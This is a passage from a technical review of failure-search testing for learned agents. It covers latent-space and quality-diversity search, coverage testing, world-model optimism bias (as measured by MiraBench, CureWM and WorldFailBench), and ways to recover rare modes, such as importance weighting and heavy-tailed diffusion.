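| MNIST (digits) | 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 4.39% | 0.152 |
| MNIST (digits) | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 9.31% | 0.252 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1 (no truncation) | 431 | 23 | 5.33% | 0.240 |
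| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 6.12% | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 (no truncation) | 275 | 13 | 4.72% | 0.424 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 10.7% | 0.383 |

On MNIST, truncation at 0.6 doubled the fault rate and raised the number of valid failures from 11 to 20. These two gains are largely the same, because the fault rate is the number of valid failures divided by the number of starting codes. Diversity fell by 22% on MNIST, 31% on Fashion MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

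Truncation probably makes sense for someone who needs valid failures with as little human checking as possible. There is less reason to truncate if the concern is missing a kind of failure, because the extra failures truncation yields resemble one another more.

Getting more valid failures doesn't always reduce diversity. On MNIST, truncation at 0.8 gave more valid failures and slightly higher diversity, although averages over 11 and 16 images are unreliable. The adaptive method lowers ψ for each starting code only as far as necessary to produce an acceptable image. It did best on MNIST, with 15 valid failures from only 161 starting codes and the highest diversity. On CIFAR-10 it did not really improve results, with 13 valid failures from 255 starting codes.

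The study looked for ambiguous images on the border between two classes, not for rare modes, so it doesn't measure how many rare modes truncation removes. It does suggest that searching without truncation, then applying it to malformed cases, is safer. In one example, an image that was invalid at ψ = 1 became valid at ψ = 0.55, and the classifier got the valid version wrong.

### Quality-diversity search

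An optimiser that looks for the single worst case tends to return variations on that case. A quality-diversity search keeps the best case it finds in each of many categories. In the most common version it works like this:

1. The tester chooses a few measurable features, such as the light level and the pedestrian's speed, and divides their ranges into a grid of cells.
2. The search takes a case already in the grid, called the archive, and changes its code slightly.
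3. The generator produces the new case, and the simulator runs the agent in it.
4. The new case enters the cell that matches its features if the cell is empty or if the agent does worse than in the case already there.

The method can keep an unusual case even when the agent handles it fairly well, and later changes to that case may lead to a failure.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used such a search to find surroundings and human behaviour that make an assisting robot fail, for example by picking the wrong object. Random sampling of the same inputs covered only a small region of the features. This can happen even when no single setting is rare. For example, if a feature is the sum of ten independent settings, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, random sampling gives a sum above 9 only once in about 3.6 million draws.

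*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021) searched the latent space of a GAN that generates environments for a human and a robot to work in. The goal was to find environments where the team did very well or very badly, spread across features such as how the two divided the work. The paper searched latent codes because changing an environment's tiles directly can lead to unrealistic layouts. GAN outputs often break logical rules, so a separate step repaired each environment to make it solvable. Sampling the GAN at random and repairing the results was an inefficient way to get variety.

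Quality-diversity search is still in use. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies it to models that control robots from images and instructions. But an archive can only hold cases that the search can produce. If the search changes latent codes, the archive is also limited to cases that the generator can produce.

### Latent codes against explicit parameters

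Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021), in *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*, measured how much variety a search loses by working in a latent space. They used simple two-dimensional shapes. Eight control points with two parameters each define an outline, so 16 numbers describe a shape completely. A program turns these numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image.

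The researchers drew 512 random shapes and trained a VAE on them. They ran two quality-diversity searches from the same starting set, one that changed the 16 parameters and one that changed the VAE's codes. Each search made 32 new shapes in each of 1,024 rounds and kept an archive of 512. Whenever the archive grew too large, the search discarded the less symmetrical shape of the most similar pair. Both searches used the VAE's codes to judge similarity, so they differed only in how they made new shapes.

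Over ten repeats, the parameter search produced significantly more diverse shapes than the latent search, whether the latent codes had 8, 16 or 32 numbers. The longest codes had twice as many numbers as the original description, so short codes can't explain the latent search's lower diversity. The latent search did find more symmetrical shapes, which was the goal it was optimising.

Hagg and colleagues also trained a new VAE on the varied shapes that the parameter search had found and repeated the comparison. The gap narrowed but remained significant.

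An earlier experiment in the same study helps explain the result. The researchers took five basic shapes, varied the size and rotation of each, and left some combinations out of training. The VAEs reproduced the missing combinations best when these lay between the training examples and worst when they were beyond the largest or smallest ones. The encoder still gave the poorly reproduced shapes distinct codes. Hagg and colleagues therefore recommend using a latent space mainly to measure how similar two cases are, and making new cases from explicit parameters wherever these exist.

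The experiment tested shapes, not agents, and it favoured the parameter search because the researchers had built the shapes from the 16 parameters, which could therefore describe every possible shape. Nobody has such a complete description of street photographs. Both searches also used a step size of 0.1, which may change a shape by different amounts in the two spaces and could explain part of the gap. Hagg and colleagues tested only VAEs and say that more complex applications need further work.

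### Evidence in favour of latent search

Latent search can find many more failures than a search of the original settings. In *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Humeniuk and Khomh (2025) report that a tool called RILaST found 3 to 4.6 times more failures than baseline methods.

The experiments used two simulated systems. A drone had to fly past one to three boxes without coming within 1.5 metres of them, and each test was described by 19 numbers. A lane-keeping car had to follow a road described by 17 curvature values, and it failed if more than 85% of the car left the lane. Each search was limited to 200 simulations for the drone or two hours for the car.

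RILaST trains its VAE on 10,000 generated tests rather than on recorded data. To produce them, it runs an ordinary genetic algorithm 50 times, using a stand-in for the simulator that takes little compute. For the drone, the stand-in is the length of the path a planning program finds around the boxes, and for the car it is the sharpest bend in the road. After the VAE is trained, a second genetic algorithm searches its latent space using the real simulator.

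In the drone tests, RILaST found about 4.6 times as many failures as the same kind of search on the original 19 numbers, and 12.2 times as many as random testing. AmbieGen is a fairer comparison because it uses the same stand-in to choose which tests to simulate. RILaST found 59% more drone failures than AmbieGen and about three times as many lane-keeping failures.

Humeniuk and Khomh also trained VAEs on random tests, which separates the effect of the latent space from that of the training data.

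| Tests used to train the VAE | Drone failures, compared with the best search of the original settings | Lane-keeping failures, compared with the best search of the original settings |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No clear difference | 1.7 times as many |
| Selected with the stand-in | 3.6 times as many | 4.1 times as many |

For the drone, almost all of the gain came from training the VAE on tests that already looked difficult. For the car, the latent space helped on its own, and training on the selected data added a further factor of 2.4. Selecting the data took 4.7 hours for the drone and 0.9 hours for the car. This is done only once, and the time is not included in the search budgets.

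*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) reports a larger advantage for latent search in a different problem. It uses a behavioural foundation model, a network that learns from recorded movements and produces a different behaviour for each latent code. The latent search changed a code of 50 numbers, while the comparison methods changed the roughly 20,000 weights of a control network.

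On walking and running tasks, which reward steady progress, latent search did only modestly better than methods that searched weights. On harder tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze and moving a cube, those methods filled few cells and scored close to zero, while latent search did well. A search that compressed the weights with a VAE also failed, so compactness alone doesn't explain the difference.

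But Bendib and colleagues searched for policies, the rules by which an agent acts, rather than test scenarios. The alternative to latent search, randomly changing a network's weights, was very poor because it almost never produces sensible behaviour. The result probably applies best to test cases such as photographs, where random changes to the pixels mostly produce noise. It is less relevant to test cases that a few explicit numbers describe well, such as a road or a set of boxes.

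The study by Bendib and colleagues also supports Hagg and colleagues on the limits of a latent space. They write that behaviours outside the trained space "remain inaccessible", and that the variety of the training data limits the variety of the search. Models trained on random exploration gave better results than models trained on expert behaviour, because the expert data covered fewer kinds of behaviour. A team training a generator for testing might similarly prefer broad data to a large set of ordinary, well-driven trips.

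### Why more failures can mean fewer kinds

A count of failures mostly measures how often a search returns to places where the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails in low sun and with bicycles at night. One search finds 300 failures, all in low sun. Another finds 40, of which 38 are in low sun and two are with bicycles. Developers would learn about the bicycle problem only from the second search, even though it found fewer failures.

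In the drone tests, a tool called TUMB found 33% more failures than RILaST, but the average distance between its failing tests was 2.35 times smaller.

Average distance is a better guide than the count, but it can also hide a missing kind of failure. One bicycle failure among 100 failures appears in only 2% of the pairs of failures, so losing it barely changes the average. Humeniuk and Khomh also measured the distance between tests rather than between the ways the agent failed, partly because chance variation in the simulator affects the agent's behaviour. Two very different roads may expose the same weakness, such as entering a sharp bend too fast.

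Training on selected tests can narrow a search further. If the stand-in favours roads with sharp bends, the VAE learns from few roads where a car might fail on a gentle curve. Humeniuk and Khomh suggest that the selected tests were less varied than the random ones, and they could shorten the VAE's codes by about 16% to 18% and still reproduce the selected tests about as well. So the selection that produced more failures may also have made other kinds harder to find. RILaST's lane-keeping failures were about as diverse on average as those of the other tools, but a rare kind could still have been lost.

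### Covering improbable codes on purpose

*CIT4DNN*, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, spreads tests systematically over a latent space instead of following a score, and aims some of them at the space's low-probability regions.

They use combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. The tester divides the possible values of each number in the code into ranges, then chooses tests so that every combination of a few ranges from different numbers occurs at least once. For example, a code of 8 numbers with 5 ranges each has 390,625 full combinations but only 700 pairs of ranges from different numbers. Each test covers 28 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 700.

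CIT4DNN also limits where in the latent space the codes may lie, so that the tests include rare inputs. For example, if each code consists of 8 standard normal numbers, half of all codes have a length below about 2.7, and only 1 in 10,000 is longer than about 5.6. A tester who wants rare cases can choose codes longer than 5.6 directly instead of waiting for random sampling to produce them.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that rare inputs may not expose a model's weaknesses. This is a fair criticism of the method's efficiency, since it spends tests on rare cases that the agent handles well. But its independence from the score helps a tester who is worried about missed modes, because the method can reach an underweighted mode even when the score has no gradient leading there.

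CIT4DNN works only if the underweighted mode lies among the improbable codes that the method covers. Such a mode can also occupy a tiny region among codes of ordinary length, where a coarse division into ranges could miss it. Duan and colleagues also note that CIT4DNN counts a failure when two models disagree about a case. Two models trained on similar data could mislabel a pedestrian with a bicycle in the same way, and the method would record no failure.

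Dola, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that CIT4DNN reaches 100% test adequacy, meaning that the tests contain all the required combinations of latent features. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa define this measure over the latent space of a VAE in *Input Distribution Coverage*. Tests from a VAE that had lost the bicycle mode could therefore also reach 100%.

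### Settings to choose

- **Starting codes.** Start some searches from the prior and others from encoded real examples of each rare case on the team's list. If the generator can reproduce a pedestrian with a bicycle from its code, a search can vary that code directly. Check the decoded case first.
- **Limits on the codes.** Repeat the search with a strong, a medium and a weak penalty. For long codes, penalise unusual lengths or keep the length fixed, as Bendib and colleagues do. Record the limit with the result, since it determines how improbable a case the search could have reached.
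- **Truncation.** Set ψ to 1 during the search.
- **Features of the archive.** Choose features that describe the scene, including the factors that mattered in known incidents. If the list includes pedestrians with bicycles, make the object that a pedestrian is pushing a feature of its own.
- **Division of the budget.** Use part of the budget for optimisation and part for a method that ignores the score, such as random sampling or combinatorial testing. Make several independent runs instead of one long one.
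- **Human checks.** Have people judge a sample of the failures and a sample of the cases that the agent passed, since a pass on a malformed case is no evidence of safety either.

### Signs of a blind spot

An archive that stops filling is the easiest sign to notice. The empty cells may describe impossible cases, the search may be stuck, or the generator may be unable to produce the missing cases. To tell these apart, a team can place its held-out real records in the same grid. Suppose the grid has 400 cells, real records occupy 310, and the search stops after filling 280. If 45 cells contain a real record but no generated case, those cases exist, and the team should try to reconstruct them with the generator.

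Some other signs call for the same check:

- Many of the worst cases lie right at the limit on the codes, so there may be worse ones just outside it.
- A weaker penalty brings valid failures of a new kind, which suggests that the earlier limit was too tight.
- A longer search adds failures but no new kinds, or independent runs keep ending in the same few cells.
- Nearly every case beyond a certain distance is malformed. The agent's behaviour on realistic cases of that kind is then unknown.
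- Searches that start from a rare case quickly drift back to common ones, for example when the bicycle fades away after a few steps.

An archive can also miss rare cases when every cell is full. If its only features are light and walking speed, a pedestrian with empty hands falls in the same cell as one pushing a bicycle, so the grid can be full without containing any bicycles.

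## Checking a learned simulator that also predicts the outcome

In most of the searches described so far, a generator supplied the scene and a conventional simulator computed what happened after the agent acted. A world model is a learned simulator that does both. It takes the current view and the agent's next action, and predicts what the cameras will record next. Testers then don't have to build a simulator by hand or use a real robot, but they can miss failures in a new way. Even when the search includes the rare case and the agent makes a mistake, the world model can still generate a video with a good outcome.

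In the running example, 100,000 scenes from a faithful generator contain about five bicycle failures. If a world model replaces 80% of real failures with successes, the tester should expect to see one, and the chance of seeing at least one falls from 99.3% to about 63%. If the generator also produces the bicycles a hundred times too rarely, that chance falls to about 1%. Guided search also becomes less effective, because its score comes from the predicted outcome.

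General coverage scores and counts of rare cases can't show whether a learned simulator predicts the wrong outcome for a rare case, because they measure only whether the case is present.

### Optimism bias

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, a benchmark published in May 2026, call the problem optimism bias. They take a sequence of robot actions that succeeds, alter it so that it should fail, and keep the starting scene the same. Then

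optimism bias = P(the predicted video shows success | the action really fails).

A value of 0 means that the world model preserves every failure, and 1 means that it always predicts success.

Their proposed cause is that robot data sets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They describe a world model's prediction as a product of two factors:

P(video | scene, action) ∝ P_prior(video | scene) × P_residual(video | scene, action).

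If nearly every training video that starts with a robot hand near a cup ends with the cup on a shelf, the first factor makes that ending much more likely. If the prior odds of success are 99 to 1, the action would have to favour failure by a factor of 99 to make the two endings equally likely.

The benchmark uses six alterations: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, shaking during contact, a tilted wrist and an overshoot on approach. Across 12 model configurations, the share of failures preserved ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, and nine configurations preserved fewer than half. One result fits the proposed cause well. Further training of a small version of a robot world model called DreamDojo on one robot's data raised its completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but cut the failures it preserved from 48.7% to 23.1%. (A larger version preserved 12.8% both before and after.)

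These percentages may not be reliable, because Yang and colleagues describe the altered actions as guaranteed to fail but never carried them out. A later study ran the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. The robots and the strength of the alterations differed, so that share may not apply to Yang and colleagues' sequences, but it makes the guarantee doubtful.

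The automated judge also compares the altered prediction with the normal one and counts the world model as optimistic if the object ends up in much the same place. A model that predicts failure for both would therefore count as optimistic, while one whose videos vary randomly would score well. The top scorer, Wan 2.1, completed only 58% of normal tasks. Some models take instructions in words, and one "failure" prompt, for a tilted wrist, ends with the robot putting the apple on the shelf, so a model that shows a success there is following its instructions.

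### Failures with verified outcomes

Measuring how many real failures a world model misses requires carrying out the altered actions. Xu, Hu and colleagues did this in *World Models Dream of Success* (October 2026), using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. They kept the actions of a successful demonstration up to a chosen moment, altered the rest at several strengths, ran the full sequence in LIBERO's simulator, and recorded whether the robot succeeded.

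The main model they test, Cosmos Policy, predicts a value for each action sequence, and they count a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. Optimism is the share of verified failures with a value above 0.5, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes with a value of 0.5 or below. They also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

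The proposed repair, CureWM, adds 242 altered sequences that failed and 580 that succeeded to the official training data, then trains the released model further without changing its design. All the added sequences came from LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four task suites.

| Task suite | Training data | Optimism | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO-Goal | Official | 79.5% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
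| LIBERO-Goal | Official plus altered actions | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Official | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.522 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Official plus altered actions | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | Official | 53.8% | 57.4% | 0.466 |
| LIBERO-Object | Official plus altered actions | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | Official | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
| LIBERO-10 | Official plus altered actions | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

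The LIBERO-Goal test contains 484 verified failures. The model trained on official data alone predicted failure less often for these (about 20%) than for the successes (31%).

Optimism alone is not enough to judge a world model. On LIBERO-10, the model's optimism was only 2.5% because it predicted failure for nearly everything. It also labelled 99% of successes as failures, and its AUROC was no better than chance.

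On LIBERO-Goal, the repaired model is useful for choosing which cases to rerun, but not for deciding the final result. Suppose a search produces 1,000 cases and the agent fails in ten. At the measured rates, the repaired model would flag about seven of those failures, along with 376 successes. A tester who reran only these 383 cases in a trusted simulator would miss about three failures. The unrepaired model would flag about 309 cases, including only two of the failures, whereas 309 cases picked at random would include about three.

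The 30% figure is also the best of four training runs. The others gave 37.6% to 43.0%, and the average was 37.9%.

The original 80% optimism may partly reflect familiar scenes, since most of the 484 failures start from demonstrations that are also in the official training data. On the other 53, optimism was 28.3% before the repair and 11.3% after it. Those 53 come from only three demonstrations, so the tasks could also explain the difference.

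The repair helped with some kinds of failure more than others. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed near 0.5 for shaking during contact. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35.0% to 68.4%. When Xu and colleagues left tilted wrists out of the added data, optimism on one group of those failures was 69.7%, compared with 57.6% for the released model. A repair aimed at the failures a team has thought of therefore may not help with others.

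Xu and colleagues also tested a world model that predicts only video, using a real robot arm that moves a cup. They counted a prediction as success-like if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Over two evaluations, a model trained only on successes gave success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failures, and a repaired model did so for 10 of 30. But this measure probably overstates how often the models wrongly predict success. In the first evaluation, it counted 13 of the unrepaired model's 15 predictions as success-like, while human judges saw a success in only eight. For the repaired model, it counted six, while the judges saw no successes.

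Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions, so retraining it changes the agent. On a benchmark of kitchen tasks, one version of the repair cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. A tester should use the repaired copy only as a simulator and leave the agent under test unchanged.

### Does rarity explain the optimism?

A shortage of failures in the training data does not seem to be the main reason for the world model's optimism. Failures already made up 300 of the 2,000 records in the official data. When Xu and colleagues repeated those failures to make 822 extra training records, optimism fell only from 79.5% to 78.3%.

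They then compared two sources of new failures. The first was 8,000 episodes of the robot's own policy, which produced 238 failures, and the second was their stock of altered actions. They took 140 failures from each source, with the same number per task, added the same 580 successes to both training sets, and trained for the same length of time on each. The gap in the table is the average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones.

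| Added failures | Optimism | Average value, failures | Average value, successes | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (official data only) | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 fresh policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 altered-action failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Adding more of the missing outcome is evidently not enough by itself. Fresh failures reduced optimism mostly by lowering the values of both failures and successes. Altered actions lowered the values of failures much more than those of successes, so the gap between the two was about nine times as large as with fresh failures.

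A short argument suggests why. If every starting situation in the training data comes with only one action, a model can fit all the recorded outcomes from the situation and ignore the action. Now add a pair of examples that share a situation, where one action succeeds and the other fails. A model that ignores the action must give both the same success probability p, and its loss on the pair is

−ln p − ln(1 − p) ≥ 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39.

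If a success and a failure differ only in the action taken, a model that ignores the action can do no better than predict a 50% chance of success for both, for a total log loss of 1.39. A model that uses the action to predict 90% for the success and 10% for the failure has a total loss of 0.21, so training on such pairs favors models that use the action.

This proves only that a model can ignore the action when it has no such pairs, and real networks train on more complicated objectives. The experiment doesn't settle the cause either because, as Xu and colleagues note, the two sets of failures also differed in type, timing and coverage. The test also favoured altered actions, because all 484 test failures came from the same kinds of alteration. A tester cares more about an agent's natural failures, and the gap might have been smaller in a test on those.

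As a control on the labels, Xu and colleagues trained another model with every altered sequence marked as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. Its optimism on the training failures was 10.3%, lower than CureWM's 16.9%, but its average value for successful actions dropped to 0.147. A team that marks altered sequences as failures without checking their outcomes can mistake a pessimistic simulator for an accurate one.

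### Letting the agent act inside the world model

The tests above give the world model a fixed list of actions. In a real search the agent reacts to the generated view, so one wrong frame can change everything it does afterwards. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, also from October 2026, test this closed loop. They start an agent from the same recorded scene in a world model and in a reference environment, which is either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. They then compare the failures in three ways:

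- **Failure reason.** Did the agent choose the wrong target or order of steps (a planning failure), or try the right step and bungle it (an execution failure)?
- **Failure stage.** At which step, such as grasping or placing, did the task go wrong?
- **Failure boundary.** When a small change to the scene makes the agent's success rate drop, does it also drop in the world model?

The main experiments cover seven world models and five agents on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulator a second time, which measures how much results vary by chance.

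| Measure on RoboTwin | Seven world models | Simulator run again |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average error in the frequency of planning and execution failures | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation across agents in how often they fail at each stage | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average error in the change in success rate at a boundary | 45.9 to 71.9 points | 0.5 to 2.0 points |

In one task, arranging blocks by size, an agent failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference episodes and failed while placing a block in 16%. In the DreamDojo world model, those figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing when the agent mainly needed to improve at grasping.

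For the boundary test, Zhang and colleagues changed an object's position, orientation or size in small steps. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured those rates again with new runs. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut an agent's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

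Of the 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs), 400, or 95.2%, understated the change in success rate. The comparisons share scenes, so they aren't independent. The pairs were also selected for large real changes, so a world model that barely responds to the scene will understate nearly all of them. The test would not catch a model that predicts boundaries where none exist. But understating real boundaries is a serious fault in a failure search, which tries to find the small scene changes that cause these large changes in success rate.

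The world models sometimes predicted too many failures rather than too few. In a LIBERO task, an agent failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of reference episodes, depending on its training, but in 98% to 100% of those DreamDojo simulated. Turning a book lowered another agent's success rate from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% for both positions. A tester using such a simulator would see many failures but learn little about where the agent really fails.

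### Why agreement on success rates is not enough

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which success rates in a world model agreed with real-world performance, but they found weaker agreement in their own tests. On RoboTwin, the best of the seven models had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference success rates, and the other six ranged from −0.307 to 0.260. A second run of the simulator had a correlation of 0.942. Each correlation uses only five agents per task, so the individual figures are rough.

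A world model's predicted failure rates can correlate well with the real ones and still be too low. Suppose four agents really fail in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases, and a world model misses 80% of each agent's failures. The agents then appear to fail in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of cases. These rates rank the agents correctly and have a correlation of 1 with the real rates.

A world model that has passed such a comparison may be good enough for choosing between agents, but determining whether one agent has a dangerous failure requires evidence about individual failures. The best model by success rate had a correlation of only 0.052 for the stages at which agents failed.

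### Replay known failures first

The failures in these studies are often common in reality. The humanoid robot's policies failed in 22% to 72% of real attempts at sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Such failures are rare mainly in the training demonstrations, which people record to show a robot how to succeed. Predicting success when the robot would actually drop a cup is therefore a different fault from losing a rare mode, and a world model can have both.

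Many teams can check whether their simulator is too optimistic without waiting years for failures. A robot that fails in 30% of attempts will produce about 60 failures in 200 runs. Collecting failures takes more effort when the agent rarely fails, as with the LIBERO policy, which failed in only 3% of its 8,000 episodes. In that case, it is quicker to produce failures by altering successful actions and carrying them out.

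1. Collect failures and successes with known outcomes that the world model did not train on. Include pairs with the same start and different actions, and the incidents the team has already sorted.
2. Give the world model the recorded start and the recorded actions. Ask people to judge whether each predicted video shows a success, without telling them what really happened.
3. Report optimism and false alarms together, and AUROC if the world model gives a score. Break the results down by kind of failure. If 6 of 60 failures appear as successes, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%.
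4. Let the agent act freely from the same starts, and compare how often and at which stage it fails. Run the reference environment twice to see how much of the difference is chance.
5. Test neighbouring conditions where the real success rate drops sharply, and others where it stays level.
6. During the search itself, rerun the flagged failures and a random sample of the passes in a trusted simulator or on the robot. The passes matter most, because an optimistic world model hides its missed failures among them.

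## Restoring rare modes or searching outside the generator

The remedy depends on what is wrong with the generator. If it underweights a mode, testers can sample that mode more often or give its results more weight. If it makes extreme values too mild, they can sometimes make those values more extreme after generating them. If it never produces a mode, they have to supply the missing cases or search for failures without the generator.

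### Importance weighting

Importance weighting leaves the generator alone and changes how much each result counts. Let p(x) be the real probability of a case and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. Then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the agent fails in case i and 0 otherwise. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the condition for this to work: the support of q must contain every failure.

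In the running example, the bicycle mode makes up 1 in 10,000 real cases and 1 in a million generated ones, so each generated bicycle case gets a weight of 100. Bicycle failures add 5 per 100,000 to the true failure rate. If a tester draws 100,000 generated cases, about 95% of the time no bicycle failure appears, and the estimate of this contribution is zero. In most of the remaining runs, one failure appears and counts as 100, giving an estimate of 100 per 100,000, which is twenty times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but no single run gives a result close to the true value.

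The standard deviation of the estimate is about 4.5 times the true value, compared with 0.45 times for a faithful generator. Matching the faithful generator's precision would take ten million cases, 100 times as many.

A common check for this problem is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a case's weight. It helps little here, because large weights cause error mostly when the cases that carry them are never drawn. If one bicycle case turns up among the 100,000, the effective sample size is still about 91,000, and if none turns up, it is the full 100,000.

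### Oversampling

Weights work much better when the tester draws the rare mode more often than it really occurs. Suppose a prompt for pedestrians with bicycles supplies 10% of the test cases. Each bicycle case then gets a weight of 0.001, and every other case about 1.11. A run of only 1,000 cases contains about 100 bicycle cases, of which about 50 fail, and the standard error of their contribution to the estimated failure rate is about 14% of its value.

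This calculation assumes that the prompted scenes resemble real bicycle scenes and that the team knows how common those are. If the team has found only ten bicycle scenes in 100,000 independent records, such scenes could contribute anywhere from 2.5 to 9 failures per 100,000 to the failure rate, and further simulation won't narrow that range. A tester who only wants to find failures can oversample freely without using weights.

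A team can also oversample rare cases during training. If it repeats each of ten bicycle records 1,000 times in a set of 100,000, bicycles make up about 9% of the training data. But the generator still trains on only ten distinct bicycle scenes and may learn to copy them. The search for duplicates within a mode is a good test for such copying.

### Guidance towards rare cases

Minority guidance steers a diffusion model towards cases in regions where the data are sparse, whatever those cases show. Unlike prompts and repeated examples, it doesn't require anyone to name the rare mode.

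*Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) used two additional classifiers to adjust the image at every denoising step. The resulting images were new rather than memorised, even though the training data contained few examples from low-density regions. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) introduced a measure of how unusual a sample is and let the user steer towards a chosen level of likelihood. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (Um and Ye, 2024) removed the need for outside classifiers. It estimates how typical a half-finished image is from how well the diffusion model reconstructs its own prediction of the finished image, then pushes the image towards less typical features.

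A failure search that favours unlikely cases can also turn up implausible ones, because those are unlikely too. In *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025), an ordinary diffusion planner sometimes missed usable shortcuts through a maze. Minority guidance covered more of them but also tended to add unusable paths. A further step that pulls each path back towards the valid ones reduced this problem.

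This kind of guidance is sensible when a team suspects that the model underweights some modes but doesn't know which ones. It doesn't target bicycles specifically, so most of the rare cases it produces will be rare in some other way.

### Latent resampling

A GAN's discriminator can provide the importance weights. A perfect discriminator gives a case the score D = p/(p + q), so the weight p/q equals D/(1 − D). For the bicycle mode, a weight of 100 corresponds to a score of about 0.99.

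Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, use these scores to choose latent codes. Their method, discriminator-driven latent sampling, draws a code z with probability proportional to

(prior density of z) × D/(1 − D).

It starts from a random code and takes many small steps, each partly random and partly towards codes with a higher value of this product. With a perfect discriminator, the outputs would follow the real distribution exactly, as long as the generator can produce everything in it.

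Because of that last condition, the method can restore only modes that the generator can already produce. Resampling multiplies the generator's probability for each case by a weight, so a probability of zero stays zero. Che and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Che and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional data set with 25 clusters. The generator alone reached 24.8 clusters on average, and 70% of its samples were good, meaning within four standard deviations of a cluster's centre. Resampling raised the share of good samples to 98%, but the number of clusters stayed at 24.8. They describe the result as less mode dropping, but only sample quality improved. The generator missed so few clusters at the start that the experiment couldn't have shown a large recovery.

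As a partial fix, they also propose adding a little random noise to the generator's output and searching over that noise too. The generator can then produce any image in principle, but in practice this corrects only outputs that are slightly off. If drawing a missing bicycle meant changing 500 pixels by ten standard deviations of the noise each, the noise density would fall by a factor of e^25,000.

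Even for an underweighted mode, the method needs a discriminator that scores bicycles correctly, and the discriminator was trained on as few real bicycles as the generator was.

### Heavy-tailed noise

When a generator makes extreme values too mild, the obvious remedy is to start from noise with heavier tails. The diffusion models DLPM and t-EDM do this by replacing Gaussian noise with α-stable noise and Student-t noise, respectively. Both produce very large values far more often than Gaussian noise does.

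In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (May 2026), Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello questioned whether this works, partly on theoretical grounds. The error from starting with pure noise shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/2) for the Gaussian model they study and e^(−cT) for DLPM, where T measures how long the noising process runs and c is a positive constant. This favours the heavy-tailed noise. But their bound on DLPM's training error grows in proportion to T, and the Gaussian bound has no such factor. The bounds don't establish which model has the lower total error, so their argument depends more on the experiments.

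Those experiments used two artificial heavy-tailed data sets with 150 dimensions, hourly rain and snowfall at 150 US locations, and US wildfire sizes. As a control, the researchers ran the sampler with every parameter of a heavy-tailed model's network set to zero. Any good result from this untrained network must come from the noise and the sampling procedure.

On the artificial data, the trained t-EDM produced almost the same tail as its untrained control, so its extremes could occur at about the right rate even though the model had learned little about what they look like. DLPM differed from its control, but its tail was still inaccurate. Training clearly improved the tails of both models only on the wildfire data, which have a single dimension. Cherkaoui and colleagues take this to mean that 20,000 to 25,000 training examples are enough to learn a tail in one dimension but may not be enough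 in 150.

The precipitation results are less settled. In the May study, DLPM recovered the tail fairly well in the eastern United States, but in a later paper by the same researchers, its results for that region were close to those of its untrained control.

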